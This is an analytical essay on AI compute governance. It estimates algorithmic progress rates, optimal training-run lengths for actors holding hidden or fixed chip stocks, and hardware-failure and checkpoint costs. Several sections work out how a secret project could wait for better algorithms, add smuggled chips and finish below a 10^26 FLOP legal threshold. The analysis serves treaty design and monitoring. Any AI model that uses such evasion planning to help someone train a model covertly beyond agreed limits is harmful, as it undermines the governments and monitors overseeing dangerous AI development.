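Several newer figures support the 3x estimate, though less strongly than they appear to. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5x to 10x a year. After restricting the data to open models and dividing out cheaper hardware, it attributed about 3x a year to algorithms. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the rate at about 4x in 2025. The blog post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that these two figures agree closely with the estimate by Ho and colleagues. However, prices reflect the cost of running a model, not of training it, and Amodei's figure is a guess.

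Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, distinguished catch-up progress from frontier progress. Catch-up progress is how fast the compute needed for an already achieved capability falls. Frontier progress is how much improved algorithms help the leaders advance. Catch-up may well be faster, since followers know that the capability is possible and can train on the leader's output. Catch-up progress is the relevant rate for an actor who wants a fixed capability.

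To measure catch-up, Scher grouped models from 2023 to 2025 by their score on a widely used index of benchmarks. Within each group, he fitted a line through the models that had set a new record for low training compute. Training compute fell 16x a year on the median line and 57x on a weighted average. Individual lines ranged from 2x to 30,000x, which one critic took as a sign that the method was unreliable. The critic also blamed the high average on two models with unusually wasteful training, but withdrew that objection after Scher removed both and still got a median of 16x and an average of 44x. Other objections remain, since later models may have been trained to do well on the benchmarks, and many use more compute when they answer, which training compute doesn't include. The critic still agreed that 3x was too low for catch-up, and forecast a reduction of about 13x over the following year.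 Scher expected 20x, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analyzed 809 language models using MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. They separately estimated how much more compute, progress shared across the field, and advantages of particular developers contributed to performance. Between early 2023 and late 2024, shared progress alone had the same effect as using 7.5x as much compute, or about 3.5x a year.

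| Source | What it measures | Reduction in compute or cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7x |
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training of language models, 2012–2023 | 2.8x |
| *The Price of Progress* | Cost of running open models | 3x |
| Scher | Catch-up, including post-training, 2023–2025 | 16x (median) or 57x (weighted average) |
| Mertens and colleagues | Progress shared by all developers, 2022–2025 | about 3.5x |
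| Epoch AI (Ho's best guess) | All training, including post-training | 10x, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x |

Estimates in official summaries differ at least as widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2x to 6x, while *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, gives 3x to 60x. The lower figures mostly describe pre-training or progress that everyone shares, and the higher ones also include post-training, better data and imitation of stronger models.

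At 10x a year, the newcomer in the opening example would match the 3.2-year run in 18 hours. This is hard to believe, and Ho also finds his own figure hard to believe. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so 10x a year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times more efficient, although the two designs are not very different. He attributes the gain mostly to better training data, along with a few inventions that help more in larger runs. A direct comparison implies a lower rate of 2x to 5x a year, since the open model gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 and does far better on a standard knowledge test. For a run lasting several years, that range is easier to defend than 10x, though catch-up over a single year may be much faster.

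### Do the gains depend on scale?

Ho and colleagues' figures imply that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues looked for the sources of this gain by training small Transformers and varying one component at a time, but could explain a factor of less than 10. Published estimates for the innovations they had not tested contributed another factor of less than 10, which leaves a factor of more than 200 unexplained.

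They argue that the largest gains grow with the size of the run. By Epoch AI's reading of their experiments, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM rose from 6.3x at 10^15 FLOP to 26x at 3 × 10^16. Extending the two curves to the scale of 2023 accounts for most of the missing efficiency. If so, much of the apparently steady progress would come from using the same few inventions in ever larger runs, and a developer whose compute stays constant would see slower progress than the published rates suggest.

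This matters less for a small ungoverned cluster than it first appears. The experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, which 100 H100s complete in about ten seconds. A year on the same chips yields 3 × 10^24 FLOP, well above the roughly 10^23 to which the team extrapolated its curves. Such a cluster would already get most of the Transformer's advantage and would miss only inventions whose benefits appear at even larger scales. The extrapolation also spans five orders of magnitude, and the experiments did not vary training data or post-training.

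Mertens and colleagues found the largest savings in small models. The compute needed for a low score on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold from its January 2023 level among major developers, and almost 8,000-fold when small developers are included. But at the frontier, greater compute explained 80% to 90% of performance. Benchmark scores reflect better data, fine-tuning and learning from stronger models, which the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues mostly leave out. Together, the two studies suggest that a small cluster gains little from new architectures but a good deal from new data and post-training, which are also easier to add to a run in progress.

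In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a University of Chicago team reviewed the literature and ran some small tests. They found that the largest advances had historically needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. An isolated group with few chips could therefore use such methods once somebody else had proved them, but would struggle to develop its own.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

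Most of these estimates use data that ends in 2025 or earlier, and progress may have sped up since. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct evidence. Staff at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining internal data on released and unreleased models and found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, and tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration.

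If training compute grows no faster than before, doubling the pace of capability progress requires g_S to more than double. METR's main public measure was a combined benchmark score, which depends on effective compute, and so on both training compute and algorithms. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much faster algorithms must improve to supply the whole acceleration. If they previously contributed half of the growth in effective compute, algorithmic progress must triple to double the total. If they contributed two thirds, it must rise 2.5-fold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, arrives at the same range of 2.5 to 3.

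These multiples apply to the growth rate, so a yearly factor of 3x would become between 16x and 27x. With chips improving 1.35x a year, the 1/g formula would then give a longest worthwhile run of less than four months. Anyone training for a year or more would finish with badly outdated methods, if the new methods were available to others.

There are good reasons not to use these figures as g_S for the whole field. According to Lorica, the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4x when models from other companies are included. The evidence also comes mainly from tasks with clear answers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks that public data on released models could still fit a single jump followed by a return to the old pace, and that only the unreleased models rule this out.

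The speed-up may instead have been a one-time gain for each company. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's did the same in late 2025, so Anthropic may just have reached the benefits of large-scale reasoning training later. METR had seen evidence that outsiders have not, which gives its judgment some weight, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. For now, the assessment is a strong reason to take the upper half of the range for g_S seriously at the frontier, but only a weak reason to raise it for anyone else.

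### Who gets the better methods

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove information that could help other developers move faster. A secret method of this kind speeds up the frontier without reducing the compute an outsider needs. The outsider's g_S depends on what gets published, what leaks, and what others can work out from finished models. An isolated project may therefore fall further behind the leaders each year even though its own run is not going out of date any faster.

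Mertens and colleagues estimate that Microsoft gets about 60 times as much performance per operation as a typical small developer, and DeepSeek 2.3 times as much, which gives some idea of how much algorithmic progress stays private. These gaps partly reflect skill, but also access to good data and to larger models whose outputs can be used for training. Microsoft, for example, trained its small Phi models largely on text generated by other models. Efficiency also varies within a single company, where the top tenth of models turn compute into performance at least 41 times as efficiently as the bottom tenth, after adjusting for release date. A skilled developer may therefore still produce an inefficient model.

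Openly published algorithmic progress is the main worry for those who set compute limits. Scher and Thiergart list algorithmic progress among the core difficulties of verification. *The Closing Window* warns that governments would have to keep lowering the threshold for monitored clusters as small, unmonitored clusters became able to train dangerous models. If progress continued until a single consumer graphics card could train such a model, limits on compute would no longer work.

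Some proposed agreements would restrict research, which would slow algorithmic progress but also lengthen the optimal training run. If algorithms stopped improving and only chips got better, the optimal length would rise to 3.3 years. Someone training in secret would then need more compute to reach a given capability, but would also be at less of a disadvantage from a very long run.

### Starting from an open-weight model

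Anyone can download an open-weight model and get the result of all the compute used to train it. A group that starts from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, skips about three years of pre-training on 100 H100s. It also inherits DeepSeek's architecture, data selection and post-training, including details the company may never have described.

Further training on a small cluster adds comparatively little general ability. In a year, 100 H100s could add about a third to the model's pre-training compute. Mertens and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in compute raises the log-odds of a correct answer on MMLU-Pro by 0.79. At that rate, a third more compute would raise a model's score from 50% to about 52%. Post-training on a narrower subject can achieve much more with the same effort, so regulators have more reason to worry about what people do with an existing model on a small cluster than about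 the size of the model they could train there from scratch.

A developer can also train a smaller model on the output of a larger one, called the teacher, in a process known as distillation. Epoch AI cites the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. Official compute figures normally exclude the compute used to train the teacher, so distillation makes a run look far more efficient than the whole process was. Distillation helps a developer reach a fixed capability that an existing model already has, but it offers no obvious way to surpass the best available teacher.

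Both shortcuts weaken the case for a multi-year run from scratch. As long as developers keep publishing weights as close to the frontier as V4-Pro's, a freely downloadable model will probably surpass the one being trained well before the run ends. An agreement that stopped such releases would remove this competition but could not recall existing copies. A rule that counts only the operations in the latest run would also miss nearly all the compute behind a model built on one of those copies.

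## The limit for an actor with a fixed stock of chips

The published limits on run length assume an owner who can wait and then buy better chips, but a secret project may be unable to buy them. *The Closing Window* suggests that governments expecting a ban on advanced AI might stockpile chips beforehand. It also says that newly made chips would be considerably easier to track than those already sold. If both points are right, a secret project would start with the chips it had hidden and get few more, so waiting would mainly bring it better algorithms.

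### Taking chips and budgets out of the formula

A fixed cluster performs the same number of operations in a year whenever the run starts. Suppose it performs R useful operations a year, and A₀ is the efficiency of today's algorithms. A run that starts L years before a deadline D, and keeps the methods it started with, then yields

effective compute = R × L × A₀ × e^(g_S × (D − L))

This has the same shape as the expression that Sevilla and colleagues maximised for a buyer of chips, with g_S in the place of g_H. The optimal run length is therefore

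L = 1/g_S

If algorithms improve 3x a year, g_S is 1.10 and the optimal run length is 10.9 months. That is about two months more than Epoch AI's limit of 8.6 months, because algorithms already accounted for most of the progress behind that limit. At 1.5x a year, the optimum is 30 months. If algorithms stop improving, there is no optimum, because each further month adds as much as the one before for as long as enough chips keep working.

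The value of the extra time is easier to see if we compare a long run with one that uses the same chips and ends on the same day but lasts only three months, the usual length at the frontier.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Optimal run length | Effective compute at that length, compared with three months | Effective compute of a two-year run, compared with three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | No limit | 8x |
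| 1.5x | 30 months | 4.0x | 3.9x |
| 2x | 17 months | 2.5x | 2.4x |
| 3x | 10.9 months | 1.8x | 1.2x |
| 10x | 5.2 months | 1.1x | 0.14x |

If algorithms become three times more efficient each year, choosing the best run length instead of three months is worth as much as having 1.8 times as many chips. A two-year run performs eight times the operations of a three-month run, but its methods are 21 months older and so 6.8 times less efficient. Running 1,000 H100s for two years is therefore about as good as running 1,200 for three months. A long run is a poor substitute for more chips while algorithms improve this fast and the new methods are public.

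A longer run is a better substitute if it can absorb some new methods while in progress. If half of the 3x annual improvement can be added later, the run falls behind by only 1.7x a year. The optimal length then rises to 22 months, and a run of that length achieves about three times as much as a three-month run.

Owners of a fixed stock also lose less than buyers do by running too long. For a buyer, a run of 3.2 years yields about 14% of what the same money could have achieved by the same date. With a fixed stock the figure is 28%, because waiting to start would have given the owner better algorithms but not better chips. If algorithms improve only 1.5x a year, the fixed-stock figure is 96%.

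### Slower progress makes longer runs worthwhile

Some proposed rules would deliberately reduce g_S. Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well as compute because capabilities could keep improving through one if only the other were restricted. Limits on compute may also slow research indirectly, because researchers need chips to test new algorithms, as *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out.

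A pause at the frontier would have a similar effect on anyone who learns from the leaders. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries, one six months behind the other. At first the follower gets 81% of its progress from diffusion, or knowledge that spreads from the leader, and the rest from its own research. If the leader stops, diffusion fades as the gap closes, so the follower needs 12 months to make up the six-month lag. The 81% follows from inputs Gan chose for the example and is not a measurement, but the mechanism would apply to a secret project that relies on published work.

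Slower algorithmic progress raises 1/g_S, so halving the growth rate doubles the optimal run length. The drafters of an agreement that restricts research therefore can't use today's figures to assume that nobody will find it worthwhile to train for more than a year, because the restrictions would make longer runs worthwhile.

When algorithms improve more slowly, the optimal training run is longer but produces a less capable model. If algorithms improve 3x a year, an owner with 1,000 H100s and a deadline three years away does best to wait just over two years and then train for 10.9 months. The result is equivalent to nine years of training on the same chips with today's methods. At 1.5x a year, the owner does best to wait six months and train for 30, but the result is equivalent to only 3.1 years. The slowdown nearly triples the length of the run and cuts its effective compute by two thirds.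 For a government worried about a particular dangerous capability, this is a net benefit, even though inspectors have to look for longer runs.

### The 740-day estimate

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, calculates the longest worthwhile run under the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose. The treaty aims to stop progress in both algorithms and chips, but Rahman considers a partial slowdown more realistic. After corresponding with the treaty's authors, Rahman assumes that price-performance grows 6% a year, algorithmic efficiency 50%, and investment 3%, which is roughly the growth rate of the whole economy. The formula with all three terms gives

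L = 1/(ln 1.06 + ln 1.50 + ln 1.03) = 1/(0.058 + 0.405 + 0.030) = 2.03 years

or 740 days. For today's unrestricted world, Rahman uses growth of 1.37x a year for chips, 3x for algorithms and 3.5x for investment, which gives 4.5 months. On these figures the treaty would make the longest worthwhile run more than five times as long.

Investment growth is the questionable term. Rahman includes it because a long run on a small budget will produce a worse model than a later, shorter run on a larger one. This matters to a company competing for the best model, but not to a secret project that only wants a certain capability. Such a project would have reason to wait for a larger budget only if its own budget were rising and it could spend the money on chips.

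| What improves during the wait | Today's growth rates | Rahman's restricted world |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, algorithms and budgets | 4.5 months | 740 days |
| Chips and algorithms | 8.5 months | 787 days |
| Algorithms only (fixed stock) | 10.9 months | 900 days |

Leaving out investment growth adds only 47 days to the longest worthwhile run in the restricted world, where budgets barely grow. But it almost doubles today's limit, so the treaty then lengthens the worthwhile run by a factor of three instead of more than five. For an actor with a fixed stock of chips, the hardware term also drops out, which raises the restricted-world limit to about two and a half years. Rahman's two-year figure is therefore slightly too short for an actor with hidden chips and no supplier, the kind most likely to be training in secret under such a treaty.

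The assumption about algorithmic progress matters far more than the choice of terms. Algorithmic progress accounts for 82% of the total growth rate in the 740-day calculation, and its assumed rate is a guess about how well a hypothetical treaty would work. Rahman describes the inputs as a reduction of over 75% in the rate of hardware and software progress. For software, that is roughly true of the yearly percentages, which fall from 200% to 50%. But the formula uses continuous growth rates, and the continuous rate for software falls by only 63%.

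If a stricter treaty slowed algorithmic improvement to 20% a year, the optimal run on a fixed stock of chips would last five and a half years. If the research restrictions failed completely and algorithms kept improving 3x a year, the optimum would again be 10.9 months. So 740 days is a reasonable planning figure for a moderately successful treaty, but not an upper bound.

### Reaching a fixed capability

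An actor who wants a fixed capability has no deadline and simply wants to finish as soon as possible. The rule that Gottbrath and colleagues worked out for faster computers applies here too, with better algorithms in their place. Let T₀ be the number of years the run would take if it started today. After a wait of s years the same capability requires less compute, so the run takes T₀ × e^(−g_S × s) years. The finishing date is

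s + T₀ × e^(−g_S × s)

A longer wait makes the first term larger and the second smaller. The sum is lowest when the remaining run has shrunk to exactly 1/g_S, which gives

best wait = ln(g_S × T₀)/g_S

time to completion = (1 + ln(g_S × T₀))/g_S

If T₀ is already less than 1/g_S, the owner should start at once.

An actor with 1,000 H100s might want a model as capable as one that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today. At 50% utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic, a run that starts now takes 3.2 years. If algorithms improve 3x a year, the actor can instead wait 1.14 years, train for 0.91 years and finish after 2.05 years, about 14 months sooner than by starting now.

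The delayed run performs only 2.8 × 10^25 operations, so a legal threshold fixed at 10^26 would not apply to it, even though the model is as capable as the one the threshold was meant to cover. Scher and Thiergart conclude that monitoring must cover a growing share of the world's compute, or a large share from the start, to detect training to a given capability.

Slower chips or poor utilisation delay the best plan much less than they lengthen a run started today. With 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation, a run started today would take 8 years, two and a half times as long as in the first case, but the best plan would finish in 2.9 years, only ten months later. The time to completion depends on the logarithm of T₀, so each tenfold cut in the number of chips adds a fixed delay of ln 10/g_S, or 2.1 years at 3x progress.

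The next table gives the years until each cluster could match today's 10^26 FLOP capability, at the original settings.

| Number of H100s | Starting now | Best plan, 1.5x progress | Best plan, 3x progress | Best plan, 10x progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 3.1 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 32 | 8.8 | 4.2 | 2.3 |
| 16 | 200 | 13 | 5.8 | 3.1 |

Time does make up for missing chips here. Sixteen H100s could do in six years what would otherwise take two centuries, provided they can hold and train a suitable model at all. The owner would spend most of those six years waiting for other people's research to reduce the computation the task needs enough, and the run itself would last less than a year. Training for many years on the small cluster would be the worst available plan.

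This is a more serious problem for hardware rules than very long runs are. Scher and colleagues calculate that if progress is 3x a year, the smallest cluster that inspectors must monitor to keep the same control over capabilities shrinks by a factor of three each year. Their exemption for 16 H100-equivalents would then have to shrink to a single H100 within two and a half years, or in almost seven years if progress is 1.5x a year.

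The far corners of the table deserve some scepticism because they assume that one growth rate holds for a decade or more. *Simulations* (2012), a physics text that applies the waiting rule to scientific computing, warns that Moore's law, the growth in computer power behind the rule, is an extrapolation that will fail at some point. Algorithmic progress could also stall. An owner who waited 1.14 years for improvements that never came would finish after 4.3 years instead of 3.2. Progress may also be faster than the table assumes. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* forecasts 20x catch-up progress, which is twice the table's highest rate.

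Owners of a fixed stock, though, can start now and begin again if a much better method appears, so they don't have to bet on a forecast. They have already paid for their chips, which would otherwise sit idle. Suppose a discovery during a run makes training j times as efficient. Starting again finishes sooner if the first run is less than 1 − 1/j complete, so a twofold improvement justifies a restart during the first half of the run. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. An improvement of that size would justify abandoning a run that was 85% complete.

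This weakens the argument that uncertainty favours short runs. With a fixed stock, the money is already invested in the chips, and starting early uses mainly electricity and adds some wear to the chips. A regulator who found such a run in progress could not tell from its start date when its owner expected to finish.

### Keeping up with a moving frontier

A fixed cluster that trains for two years instead of three months performs eight times as many operations. If frontier training compute grows 5x a year, it rises 25-fold over those two years. As a share of frontier compute, the two-year run at its end is therefore about a third of what a three-month run would have been at the start.

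That comparison slightly favors the three-month run, because the frontier also grows by a factor of 1.5 during those three months. With this corrected, the two-year run ends with about half the share that a three-month run would have had. The best length for a run starting today is 1/ln 5 of a year, or 7.5 months, and even that gives the cluster a share only 37% larger than a three-month run would. These figures count only operations, and frontier developers will also have adopted another 21 months of new methods by the end of the two-year run. If algorithmic progress is 3x per year, the cluster's effective compute relative to the frontier falls to about 7% of what the three-month run would have achieved.

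The result depends on how fast the frontier is growing. In November 2026, Epoch AI kept its estimate of 5x per year, with a 90% confidence interval of 4x to 6x, which means growth of 16x to 36x over two years. The trend isn't smooth, and a company can have much more compute without immediately using it for a larger final run. GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, yet OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*.

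Other indicators point to somewhat slower growth than 5x. Epoch AI reports that the computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, a rate of about 11-fold in two years. In the forum post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, Nesov estimates that the largest pre-training runs of 2026 take about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, more than twice Grok 4's total. Nesov forecasts 2 × 10^28 FLOP by 2028, a 15-fold rise in two years, and then only an 11-fold rise over the three years to 2031.

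An eightfold increase still falls short of 11x or 15x. But under Nesov's forecast for 2028 to 2031, the frontier would grow only about fivefold in two years, so a cluster that switched to two-year runs would gain on it in raw operations. This gain would come only once, because the cluster's next two-year run would perform the same number of operations as the first while the frontier grew fivefold again. To keep its position relative to the frontier through duration alone, the cluster would have to make each run five times as long as the last, so the next one would take ten years.

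A fixed stock of chips quickly loses importance as large developers add compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. A stock of 1,000 H100s was therefore equivalent to about 1% of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2023 and 0.06% two years later.

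An agreement that froze the frontier would reverse this. If no legal run exceeded Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 1,000 H100s could match that number of operations in 16 years. If algorithms improved 1.5x a year, the same chips could match Grok 4's capability in about seven years, or in three and a half at 3x a year. A government that halts its own companies therefore has more reason to worry about old hidden chips than one that lets them keep scaling up, even though the halt also slows the hidden project.

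### New chips during the run

Few stocks are completely fixed. An owner might obtain a few more chips each year through the grey market and add them at a checkpoint. If the yearly supply is a fraction r of the original stock and arrives evenly, the new chips increase the total operations of an L-year run by a fraction r × L/2. The formula divides by two because the average new chip arrives halfway through the run. A supply of 10% a year adds 5% to a one-year run and 10% to a two-year run. A supply of 50% a year adds 25% and 50%.

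An owner of 1,000 H100s might want to match the capability that a 10^26 FLOP training run produces today. Adding 100 chips a year, counting those that arrive during the wait, would bring the earliest finish forward from 2.05 years to 1.93. Adding 500 a year would bring it forward to 1.63 years. The new chips help, but at 3x progress the owner would still depend mainly on better algorithms.

Resupply also shortens the optimal run. Setting hardware progress to zero in DeLorenzo's equation for chips added mid-run, and writing g_N for the growth rate of the stock in place of investment growth, reduces it to

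L = ln(1 + g_N/g_S)/g_N

| Yearly growth of the stock | Optimal run, 3x algorithmic progress | Optimal run, 1.5x algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9 months | 30 months |
| 10% | 10.5 months | 27 months |
| 50% | 9.3 months | 21 months |
| 100% | 8.5 months | 17 months |

When the stock of chips is growing, the early months of a run contribute less of its total computation because fewer chips are working. The owner therefore loses less computation by waiting for a better method, and should start later. An actor with a steady supply of new chips would run a larger cluster for a shorter time. In the slow-progress scenario, doubling the stock every year cuts the optimal run length from two and a half years to less than one and a half.

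The flow of smuggled chips may not stay small. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5x a year, so a smuggling channel that diverted a constant share of sales would deliver 2.5 times as much computing power each year as the year before. If it supplied the equivalent of 100 H100s in the first year, it would supply 250 in the second and 625 in the third, almost doubling an initial stock of 1,000. That is far too slow to keep up with a frontier growing fivefold a year, but it would matter a great deal under a freeze.

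Gan models two countries that have stopped advancing their AI but whose data centres keep growing, with compute doubling every six months. At the start of the pause, the country that is behind would need 12 months of secret work to reach the frozen frontier. By month 24 it would need only 5.74 months, although the capability gap is unchanged, so the other country would have less time to discover the breach and respond. In Gan's main example, after 18.9 months the monitoring needed to deter a secret advance costs more than the agreement is worth to the two countries.

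These are whole countries with growing legal data centres, and Gan presents the numbers as a scenario. In that scenario, a secret effort that starts later takes less time only because compute has grown. With a constant stock of chips, an effort begun in the second year of a pause would take as long as one begun on the first day, unless algorithms had improved in the meantime.

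## Hardware failures, ageing and replacement

A longer run adds computation only while the chips keep working. A single chip seldom fails, but the chips in a training run constantly exchange results, so when one stops, the others usually stop too. Most failures delay the run by some hours and leave the chip intact. A few destroy the chip, and an owner of ungoverned chips may be unable to replace it. Judging by published records, interruptions would take up a few per cent of a small cluster's time. Permanent losses would reduce the output of a two-year run by less than a tenth if the owner can repair broken servers, but they become serious over five years or more.

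### How often failures interrupt training

The standard record of hardware failures in a long training run is *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which covers 54 days of pre-training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on up to 16,384 H100s. The job stopped 466 times. Meta planned 47 of those stops, for example to upgrade firmware. The other 419 were unexpected, and Meta attributed about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. GPU problems alone accounted for 58.7% of the unexpected stops. According to Tom's Hardware, they included 148 failures of GPUs or of NVLink, the connection between GPUs in the same server, and 72 failures of GPU memory. The servers' CPUs caused only two stops.

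Meta's 16,384 chips ran for 21.2 million chip-hours over 54 days, with about one unexpected interruption per 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, a single chip would run for almost six years between interruptions, but the whole cluster ran for only about three hours. Meta still spent more than 90% of the elapsed time on useful training. Its staff had to intervene significantly only three times, and automation handled the other interruptions.

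Newer records show rates both above and below this one. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs, with 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers. It also reports that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs has a failure every 18 minutes. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers a cluster much closer in size to a plausible ungoverned stock. It had 504 of Nvidia's B200 chips, the generation after the H100, with 480 training a 102-billion-parameter model and 24 held as spares. Training sessions there ended abnormally every 56.2 hours on average.

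Some jobs have done far worse. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a Meta figure of 7.9 hours between failures for a job on 1,024 GPUs. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) gives one restart every 14 hours for OPT-175B, an early open language model that Meta trained on 992 A100s. The next table converts all these figures to chip-hours, assuming eight GPUs per server for the 32,000-GPU job.

| Job | Chips | Time between interruptions | Chip-hours per interruption |
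|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 51,000 |
| Later Meta job | about 32,000 | 2.6 hours | 83,000 |
| Meta's largest cluster | about 100,000 | 18 minutes | 30,000 |
| Lablup's cluster | 480 | 56.2 hours | 27,000 |
| OPT-175B | 992 | 14 hours | 14,000 |
| Meta's 1,024-GPU job | 1,024 | 7.9 hours | 8,100 |

The rates differ tenfold, partly because the studies count different things. Lablup's figure of 56.2 hours counts every session that ended abnormally, whereas its failure log for the same cluster lists only 17 events in 55 days, or one per 39,000 chip-hours. Experience with a particular chip also helps reduce failures. Faults in the GPUs' computing circuits used to be the main cause of interruptions at Meta, but they fell to 7.4% of the total after engineers dealt with specific faults and removed unreliable GPUs. Memory faults then became the largest group, at 22.9%.

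That ranking also depends on the hardware. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) studied two and a half years of errors on Delta, a university supercomputer with mostly older chips, and found GPU memory over 30 times more reliable than the rest of the GPU. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* cites a finding that memory errors are 3.2 times as frequent on the H100 as on the A100. One interruption per 50,000 chip-hours is a reasonable central estimate for H100s, and one per 8,000 chip-hours is a pessimistic estimate.

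### Fewer chips for longer

If each chip causes λ interruptions an hour, a run can expect

interruptions = N × T × λ

Training compute also depends on N × T, so two runs with the same compute on the same type of chip should have about the same number of interruptions, however they divide that compute between chips and time. A thousand H100s running for two years should have about 350 interruptions, or one every 50 hours. Twelve thousand H100s would do the same work in two months with about as many interruptions, but would have one every four hours.

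At 50% utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic, a 10^25 FLOP training run would have about 56 interruptions, regardless of how many H100s it used. A run on 100 chips would be interrupted once every three weeks, and a run on 16 chips once every four months.

Each stop also wastes less computing time when the run is longer and the cluster smaller, because it idles fewer chips. If every interruption cost an hour, 350 of them would take up 2% of a two-year run but 24% of a two-month one. Very large clusters therefore need elaborate engineering that a small cluster can do without. On 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues found that restarting took up to ten of the 18 minutes between failures, which left only 44% of the time for training. They raised this to 80% with a method that restarts only the affected group of chips while the others keep training.

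One public project has attempted a run of roughly this kind. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) estimates 215 days of training for the 40-billion-parameter model in a family of open multilingual models, longer than the six months Falcon-180B took. Hardware faults were the most common interruptions. After each error, someone had to submit a new job by hand, and once the cluster had opened to other users, the job waited in a queue until enough machines were free. The team found this inconvenient but did not consider it an obstacle.

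### What checkpoints cost

After an interruption, training resumes from the last checkpoint and repeats whatever came after it. Saving more often means less work to repeat but more time spent saving. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* derives the best compromise. Let c be the time that one save takes and t the time between saves. Saving then takes up a fraction c/t of the run. Interruptions arrive at a rate of N × λ, and each costs t/2 on average, since it is equally likely at any point between two saves. The share of time lost, written L(t) and unrelated to the optimal run length L, is

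L(t) = c/t + N × λ × t/2

A longer interval shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. The slope, −c/t² + N × λ/2, is zero at the best interval:

t = √(2c/(N × λ))

Putting this back into L(t) makes the two terms equal, and the smallest possible loss is

L = √(2c × N × λ)

For Llama 3.1 405B, Epoch AI assumes that each checkpoint holds three 4-byte numbers per parameter, or 4,860 gigabytes. Meta's storage could write that in 2.43 seconds. With 16,384 chips and one interruption per 50,000 chip-hours, the best interval between checkpoints is just under four minutes, and 2.1% of training time is lost.

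A small cluster may have much slower storage. Saves took between 18 and 32 seconds at Lablup's site, so 30 seconds is a fair assumption for 1,000 chips. The owner should then save every 55 minutes and would lose 1.8%, slightly less than Meta, even though each save takes twelve times as long. The loss grows with the square root of both save time and interruption rate, so slower saves or more frequent interruptions raise it slowly. Five-minute saves would raise the loss to 5.8%, and 30-second saves with an interruption every 8,000 chip-hours would raise it to 4.6%.

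The owner doesn't need to save at exactly the best interval. For most of its run, Lablup's cluster saved every 134 minutes, although the formula recommended every 45. It lost 2.2% of that time as a result, compared with a possible 1.3%.

The formula leaves out the time needed to restart. Lablup measured an average of 33 minutes to reload the model and data, which adds 1.1% if it happens every 50 hours. Diagnosing the fault and finding working machines can take longer. Median downtime was 1.9 hours when software retried the job automatically and 3.3 hours when people retried it. Only four of the 12 automatic sequences ended in a successful restart. A 3.3-hour stop every 50 hours loses 6.6% of the time. Altogether, a 1,000-chip cluster might lose 3% to 8% of its time, or three to nine weeks of a two-year run, which is much smaller than the uncertainty about utilisation.

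### Chips that never come back

Checkpoints preserve the model but not the hardware. Suppose that each year the owner loses a fraction δ of the remaining chips, the attrition rate, and cannot replace them. After t years, a share e^(−δ × t) of the stock still works. Adding this up over a run of T years gives the useful chip-years from each original chip:

(1 − e^(−δ × T))/δ

Without attrition this would equal T, but it instead approaches an upper limit of 1/δ as the run gets longer.

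If every Llama interruption had destroyed a chip, δ would take an extreme value of 0.175 per chip per year, or one loss per 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, a two-year run would yield 1.69 chip-years per chip instead of 2, and no run, however long, could yield more than 5.7. For 1,000 H100s at the same 8-bit settings as before, that limit is 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP.

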